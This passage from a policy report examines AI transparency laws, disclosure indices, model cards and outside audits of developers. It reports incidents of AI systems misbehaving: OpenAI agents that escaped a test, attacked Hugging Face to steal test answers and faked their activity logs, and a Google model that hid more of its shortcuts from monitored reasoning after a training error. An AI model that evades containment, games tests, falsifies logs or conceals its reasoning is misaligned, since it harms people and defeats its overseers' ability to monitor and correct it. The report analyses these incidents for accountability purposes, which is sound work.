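New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an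 advocacy group, praised that bill because it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before signing it in December 2025.

Shen and colleagues are more sceptical of disclosure laws. They wrote about training data, but the three gaps they identify are also useful for judging SB 53.

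The specification gap is the difference between what legislators want to achieve and what they require companies to disclose. A statement that the datasets include personal information is little help to someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her medical records. She would need to be able to search the data for her records, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. SB 53 leaves a similar gap. According to the committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so two companies can measure the same danger differently and both comply.

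Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with food labels, a popular model for AI documentation. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. SB 53 is stronger on enforcement than AB 2013 because it names the Attorney General as enforcer and penalizes both misleading statements and breaches of a company's own framework. But it provides no routine way to find such breaches. With the audits gone, verification depends heavily on whistleblowers and on investigations that begin after something has gone wrong.

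Companies can disclose accurately without anything changing, which leaves an impact gap. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because over-reporting it was less risky for companies. AI developers could similarly publish long lists of data sources that help nobody. SB 53 narrows this gap by making a company's published commitments legally binding, but this also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless the state analyses them and shares what it learns.

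### Alleged breaches and the state's response

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI published the framework, which the law requires, in May 2026. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI gave no tiers in the system cards for its next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of at least three violations.

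OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, it may have left out a summary that the law requires. If it never assigned them, it may have broken its own framework. Outsiders could not tell which, but they could at least compare the company's published promise with its published card and ask it a precise question.

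In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an internal test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported in September that an official from the Office of Emergency Services had told legislators the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53.

The wording of the law makes that conclusion understandable. Most of its categories of critical incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed several of them to events that cause harm, another change on the committee's list. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which might count as such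 deception, but the state has room to decide that a particular case does not show the required increase in risk.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had given access. The investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could describe what the agents did but not whether deadlines or competition had led managers to ignore earlier warnings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

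California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. Neither law requires the state to show a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. As part of its case, the office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

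In the complaint, the office also attributes the attack to an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It still has to prove this, and the company's published documents probably won't be enough. The office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that came from the investigation.

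Legislators have begun to propose stronger laws. On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports as a way of bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". SB 27, introduced the same day, goes well beyond disclosure and would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the leading developers. The auditors could see how a decision was made if the law gave them access to e-mails and meetings as well as test results.

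Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a federal requirement that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would let the government see work that companies do long before a release.

### Federal pre-emption and the neutrality order

A federal law could override much of the state legislation. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft legislation that would replace many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Mission Local noted in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. SB 53 already does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract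 with a federal agency.

Federal contracts now put pressure on how developers align their models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral and not favour "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

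In December 2025, the White House's budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to obtain from vendors, at a minimum, an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for information about training, system prompts and tests for bias, among other things. The order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

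Supporters say the government should not pay for models that distort facts. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the order was light-touch because a company could keep an ideological aim if it disclosed that aim. On this reading, the order is mainly a disclosure rule and would expose choices that developers had not told users about.

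Critics doubt that companies will treat it that way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, argued that the government's campaign against "woke AI" would push developers to abandon efforts to reduce bias and make their models less accurate. The term "ideological dogma" is also vague, and the customer decides whether the vendor has complied, so a company that wants to keep a large contract may change more than the order requires.

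The order puts public pressure on companies, but its effect on a model is hard to trace. Suppose an agency complains that a chatbot's answers about affirmative action are slanted. The company rewrites its instructions to annotators and, because it trains only one model, the answers change for everyone. The agency receives an updated card with a better score on a test for political bias. Other customers may notice the new answers, but the guidance does not require the company to tell them that an agency complained.

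## What developers disclose: indices and counts

Researchers measure how much developers disclose by listing items and counting how many each developer or document covers. The best-known count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by a group at Stanford University. The average developer of foundation (general-purpose) models scored 37 out of 100 on the index in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. A developer could score 100 without disclosing any of the pressures behind its alignment decisions.

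### How the Index produces a score

The Index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each written standard it meets, with no partial credit. To earn the point for training data size, for example, it has to give a figure to at least one significant digit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the latest list into 34 "upstream" indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 on the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 "downstream" ones on how people use it and under what rules. Because all indicators count equally, a company gains as much by naming its cloud provider as by publishing the results of its risk tests.

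For the 2023 Index, the researchers gathered public information themselves. In 2024 they began asking companies to complete a report covering every indicator, which prompted companies to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators that year. These disclosures account for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

Companies have since become less willing to take part. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Seven companies wrote reports in 2025, including Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers compiled reports for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, with help from an AI agent that searched the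 companies' websites.

Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies had a week to send a first response to their draft scores, and many followed up with long e-mail exchanges and meetings. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators and gained nearly 10 points.

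A company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into reporting. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high, on average, as those the researchers compiled. Companies can include facts that outsiders could not find, but those that decline to write a report may also be more secretive.

A company can also earn points by stating that it has nothing to report. IBM explained that it had acquired no new human-generated data and received three points, one each for the sources of such data, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay and conditions. That answer is informative, but IBM also received the point for disclosing its largest government contracts after replying that it could not share customer details without consent.

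### Scores and weakest areas

IBM scored 95 on the 2025 Index, the highest result in any edition. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, followed with 72 and 66. The best-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The Stanford centre that houses the Index has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scores. They also publish each company's report with the reasons for every point, so readers can check IBM's result.

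| Area | Average score, 2025 | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Size, languages, subject matter, outside access |
| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |
| Computing power | 26% | Amount, hardware, energy, emissions |
| Impact | 29% | Products, customers, benefits |
| Acquisition of training data | 31% | Sources, licences, workers, instructions |
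| Risks | 32% | Risks considered, test results, outside testers |
| Model behaviour policy | 67% | Permitted and prohibited behaviour, style of answers, system prompt |
| Release | 69% | Release stages, risk thresholds, change log |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | What users may do, and enforcement |
| Mitigations for deployers | 75% | Tools and guidance for using the model safely |

Companies are far more open about the rules for a model than about what went into building it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. This makes the published results harder to interpret, because a model that has already seen the test questions may score highly partly from memory.

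Companies score relatively well on behaviour policies, so outsiders studying alignment decisions can often find out what a company wants its model to do, which answers the first of the five questions. It is harder to find out how the company trained the model to do it, because instructions to data workers fall under data acquisition, where most companies score badly.

### Why the average fell in 2025

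The drop from 58 to 41 overstates how much less companies disclosed, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. The researchers also raised some standards. Previously, a company could earn a point with a broad description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

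The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the Index in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, only five or six points lower than in 2024. Stricter indicators may explain part of that smaller fall. Another part may be due to Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but had theirs written by the researchers in 2025.

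Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs had reported training an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, such as helping with crimes or giving unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no similar list for Llama 4, so readers could no longer compare the two models to see whether Meta had changed its approach to medical advice.

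In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) avoided the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 indicators from the 2025 Index to 41 releases, or groups of related models, from 17 families. In ten of the families, they compared each release with its predecessor. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, the newer releases lost 38 points and gained 28.

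A total score can also stay the same when the disclosures change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two openly documented models, both scored 17 out of 24. OLMo 3 gained points for describing its web crawling, the subjects in its data and its hardware, but lost points on the amount of computing power, the provider and the models it was derived from.

Islam and Zaman's results are limited evidence of growing secrecy. They gave a new release no credit for an older document unless the developer stated that the older information still applied, so a missing cross-reference could count as a loss of disclosure. They also studied only models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and covered only pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, so their count excludes alignment training.

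No 2026 edition of the Index had appeared by early December 2026. The paper on the 2025 edition came out in a journal in 2026, so it is cited as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026). Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU now requires a public summary of that data. They wrote their data indicators to match the EU template, which should make any effect of the law easier to see.

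### Counts of model cards

Other researchers have counted what individual documents contain. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest such count, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, although users need the last two to judge whether a model suits a task.

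Liang and colleagues also ran a trial in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Adding a card was associated with a moderate increase in weekly downloads. This suggests that documentation can attract users, at least on a site that offers many similar models. But people may download a model because a card makes it look well maintained, without reading about its limitations.

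*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) covers far fewer cards but compares them with a broader standard. It draws 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, and the other five were for models that were popular on Hugging Face in early 2025.

All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results. Six included some assessment of the risks of using the model, and four of those six came from the group that earlier studies had praised. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time. Puhlfürß and colleagues conclude that developers concentrate on abilities and reliability and tend to overlook fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common each omission is.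 Because half came from a list of good examples, the sample also probably makes model cards look better than they are.

Counting disclosures is harder when developers organise their documents differently. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A search for a section called "Limitations" would therefore miss developers who discuss limitations under another heading.

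The Atlas also shows how much a score depends on the list of items being scored. It gave the most weight to safety and used language models to do the scoring. It rated xAI among the best-documented developers, at about 80%, in the same year that the company came joint last in the Stanford index. The two projects may have assessed different versions of xAI's models, but they also used different scoring criteria.

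*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public bodies, uses a third list. It scores 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions, each worth up to two points, based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. The Swiss model Apertus 70B scored highest, with 38. Its developers had designed it with the Act in mind, so the result may show that developers can document a model well when they plan for it from the start. The questions and most of the models differ from those in the Stanford index, so the *MÖVE* scores don't show that developers in general are more open than that index suggests.

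Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems. The cards contained about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. They were also hard to compare. Some concentrated on what a model could do and others on safety or the decision to release it. Even when two companies reported the same test, they had sometimes given their models different tools or different amounts of time to reason.

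Campsie and colleagues tried to condense the most useful findings into something the size of a Pokémon card. This was easier for coding or mathematics scores than for claims about alignment, which each company measures in its own way. When OpenAI calls a model its "most aligned", a reader cannot look up the same measurement in a competitor's card. Readers therefore cannot rank the two companies' models on alignment from a count showing that both discussed it.

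### What the indicators leave out

Counting disclosures is a good way to establish whether a company published something. Researchers can also compare companies fairly if they apply the same list to all of them, and can track trends if the list stays stable. Counts don't show whether a statement is true, which takes outside checks, or whether anyone uses it. They cover a company's reasons only if the list includes them.

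Wan and colleagues added several indicators in 2025 to examine the companies as well as the technology. Ten of the current indicators relate most closely to institutional pressure.

| Indicators | What a company would disclose | What it could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation chart; internal allocation of computing power | Teams, their relative size and their share of resources | Who made a decision and who objected |
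| Largest business users; largest government contracts | Names of important customers | Whether any of them asked for a change in the model |
| Coordination with governments after release; commitments to governments | Official contacts and promises | Whether these changed the model's behaviour |
| User feedback | How users can complain and the main subjects they raise | Which complaints the company acted on |
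| Regional differences in policy | Where the rules differ | Which law or government led to the difference |
| Oversight body; whistleblower protection | Who reviews a model before release; how staff can raise concerns | What the reviewers advised and whether managers overruled them |

Only IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed an organisation chart. IBM's chart lists five groups under a vice-president for AI models. The model safety group has 26% of the staff and reports to the same executive as the group for strategy and "go-to-market", which has 5%. The chart does not show whose view prevailed if the two groups disagreed.

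None of the 100 indicators covers the reasons for a behaviour policy or the incentives behind it. A developer earns the point for permitted and prohibited behaviour by publishing the rules. It could therefore score 100 while disclosing nothing about pressure on its alignment decisions. If it also lost all ten points in the table, it could still score 90, which only IBM has ever exceeded.

Even an excellent disclosure can omit information, as IBM's threshold for releasing a model shows. The company says it will hold back a model that scores below 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of hostile prompts that its own researchers published. The score is an average over seven categories, including violence, deception and leaks of personal information, and a higher score means safer answers. One of IBM's Granite 3.0 models scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in each category, for an average of about 0.85.

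IBM earned one point for the threshold and another for the results. Outsiders can confirm that the model passed and can repeat the test because the prompts are public, but they cannot tell why IBM chose 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the company would have had to delay the model. IBM would have earned the same two points whether it chose the lower figure for sound technical reasons or to avoid a delay, and it may have done either.

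## Whether the disclosures are accurate: checks by outsiders

A developer earns the same points on a disclosure index whether or not its statements are accurate. To check those statements, an outsider needs evidence to compare them with, such as the company's private records or its models' behaviour. METR compared Anthropic's statements with private records in 2026, and other researchers have tested models against their developers' published rules.

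### A risk report in two versions

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the risks of its models, including a section on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for this speedup, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which its models' capabilities improve, compared with the period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

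Anthropic wrote in the published report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage repeated the point, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

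The public wording was true of 1.97 but would have been just as true of 1.2, so a reader could not tell whether Anthropic was far from its threshold or almost on it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra notes that in the same week Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress.

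In its previous risk report, from February, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of its models automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing response as a "no". It also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still thought the conclusion was right, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research.

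### What METR saw and estimated

For its second November document, METR investigated the acceleration itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and received no access to them.

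Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. If they rose by 10 points per year before that date, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that they rose by 19 points in the following year.

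| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The interval in the first row reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval in the second row is wider because the result also depends on assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

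Access to internal data changed the apparent pattern of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that released models alone could suggest a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models never released to the public on the same timeline.

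The interviews gave some evidence of what caused the acceleration but did not settle the question. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors mattering more in late 2025.

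### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. Under the terms of the work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

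The redactions cover some of the most disputed points. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full text, says they remove METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. Mowshowitz says they also remove its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore knows that METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration, but not what it examined to reach that view. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

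Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible. If a training method doubles the pace of research, publishing it could intensify a dangerous race and end Anthropic's lead. The company would redact the same paragraph for either reason, so outsiders cannot tell from the redaction which concern weighed more.

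### Models against their specifications

Outsiders need much less access to test a behavioural specification, because they can put questions to a model and compare its answers with the published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated this. It split each specification into separate statements about behaviour, used a language model to write prompts that tested each statement, and had other models judge whether the answers complied.

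Ahmed and colleagues set a minimum standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own rules when another of the developer's models acts as the judge. A company would find it awkward to dismiss a failure on this test as an outsider's misreading. They tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements. The largest compliance gap was 20%, which is not a typical rate of failure, and the developers have since replaced the models.

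A model's answer can also depart from its specification because the rules conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote scenarios that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values. They tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios and found more than 70,000 in which the models' answers diverged significantly.

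The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. In scenarios where the 12 models had disagreed strongly, all five OpenAI models were 5 to 13 times as likely to break the Spec together. A fault in one model would not easily explain these shared failures, so they point to contradictions or gaps in the text. The three AI judges agreed only moderately on which answers complied, which suggests that the wording was ambiguous for them too. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so this was not purely an outside check, but others could repeat the method with ordinary access to the models.

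Such tests would catch a failure in the medicine-dose example. Suppose the company's specification says that its chatbot never gives a dose to a user who seems at risk of self-harm. An outsider who repeated the company's test would find that the chatbot gave a dose to 4 of 50 such users, a departure rate of 8%. But the test would not show that the company had seen the same figure before launch, or that its head of safety had objected.

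### A mistake only Google could report

Outsiders can learn some facts only if the developer discloses them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty, meant for taking shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. Developers read this text, which a model produces while working towards an answer, partly to catch misconduct. After the mistake, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

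Someone who read the model's reasoning without knowing about the error might have concluded that its behaviour had improved. Google could connect the change to the penalty because it had the training records. The disclosure gives other developers a specific fault to look for in their own training and a measured example of why they should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, describes a comparable admission. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, and it revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. Outsiders might have found the gap by chance, but they could hardly have established how long it had lasted or that nobody at the company had noticed.

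### What each level of access can answer

| Access | Example | Which of the five questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The Midas Project's comparison of OpenAI's framework with its system cards | What the company says it decided, and whatever evidence it chose to publish |
| Queries to the model | *SpecEval* | Whether the model behaves as the company says it decided; not what evidence the company used |
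| Internal data | METR's reading of the private risk report | What the company decided and on what evidence; the people, alternatives and pressures only if the records mention them |
| Staff interviews | METR's conversations with about 15 Anthropic employees | Potentially all five, as far as staff know the answers and are willing to give them |
| Embedded evaluators | The METR team at Anthropic's offices | Potentially all five, with a chance to compare what staff say with internal records |

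Evaluators often combine their own tests with information from the developer. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to query the model and read its reasoning. But its preliminary assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. A developer could influence such an assessment through the material it supplied, even if the evaluator's own tests were flawless.

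An embedded evaluator depends less on the material the company selects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. An evaluator who can search internal systems may find a document that nobody thought to provide, or notice that two teams describe the same decision differently.

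An outside check is limited by its scope. METR's assignment in the autumn was to measure the acceleration of research, so its report does not explain why Claude refuses some requests and accepts others. An evaluator with the same access could study a refusal rule, but only if the company agreed and shared product plans and customer correspondence as well as safety data.

### When the developer sets the terms

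Anthropic uses embedded evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some information could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The evaluators see the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. For instructions that would help someone build a weapon, this is clearly better than publishing them or asking the public to trust the company alone.

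The arrangement also gives the company being examined considerable power over its examiner. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but it used free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. METR says on its website that the AI companies it has worked with have provided access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. Access may matter more than the tokens, since an organisation that studies the most advanced models cannot do much of its work if developers deny it access.

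The terms have varied even between reviews at the same company. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the November assessment, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but most of its best evidence was redacted.

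METR has nevertheless published findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic, such as the miscounted survey response and the uninformative "not yet by a factor of 2". This is good evidence that Anthropic's power over access has not silenced METR, but weaker evidence that it has no effect, because outsiders cannot see whether METR held back requests or softened criticisms before publication.

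Even a careful outside review may not tell readers whether a company was right to keep evidence secret, and METR has not always taken a position on this. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, but it does not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying too heavily on confidential reviews. Accountants can audit a company because they have settled standards to apply, but researchers do not yet agree on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other scientists cannot criticise the methods or develop better ones. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.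 Anyone with enough money can repeat *SpecEval*, but repeating METR's assessment requires Anthropic's permission.

A legislature could weaken the developer's control by requiring access, much as EU law lets the AI Office demand documents. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

Confidentiality is a particular problem for questions about pressure. An embedded evaluator at the company in the medicine example might find the largest customer's complaint and the e-mails about the rival's launch. Both are commercially sensitive by almost any definition, so the company could redact them. Under the terms METR had in November, the evaluator could tell the public that something important was missing, but not that a customer had asked for the change.

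## How documentation is written and used: experiments and interviews

An accurate document still has to reach someone who understands it and can act on it. Researchers have run experiments to measure how datasheets, labels and disclosures affect readers. Interviews and fieldwork show how people write and use such documents at work, where they must also consider competitors, deadlines and managers.

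### Datasheets and ethical problems

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. Boyd gave a task to 23 people who worked on or studied machine learning. In the task, a fictional chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would find faces in security footage and later recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior".

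Participants received 171 photographs for training the software. Boyd had deliberately chosen mostly white faces (89%) and mostly men (71%), so a model trained on them might make more mistakes with everyone else. Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet, which noted the imbalance and stated that the people photographed might not have agreed to have their pictures published. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions, the last of which was directly about ethical or legal issues.

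| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Of the participants given a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without one. But the groups were very small, so even if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time.

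The recordings are more persuasive than the totals. Four of the seven participants first raised an issue while reading the datasheet. One engineer skimmed it, repeatedly saying "don't care", until reaching an answer that showed nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. The engineer then said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to think beyond the technical task.

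Participants who noticed a problem disagreed on a remedy. Four participants, all of whom had the datasheet, considered replacing the dataset. Others wanted to collect more photographs or give extra weight to the few they had of under-represented groups. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, though one of them soon decided this was probably a bad idea. They also disagreed about whether the data should match the shops' customers, match the US population or contain equal numbers from each group.

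The sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. None of the participants was Black. Boyd wrote the datasheet and had no reason to hide the dataset's faults, but a company selling the data might. No one in the study had a launch date to meet. One participant, discussing independent sources of advice, said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

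### Labels for other readers

People who buy or use AI systems may need something shorter than a datasheet. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels that summarised a model's energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. Non-experts found the labels too technical, while experts wanted more depth. Interviewees also seemed to pay more attention to energy use once they had seen it on a label, so whoever chooses what goes on a label partly decides what readers will consider.

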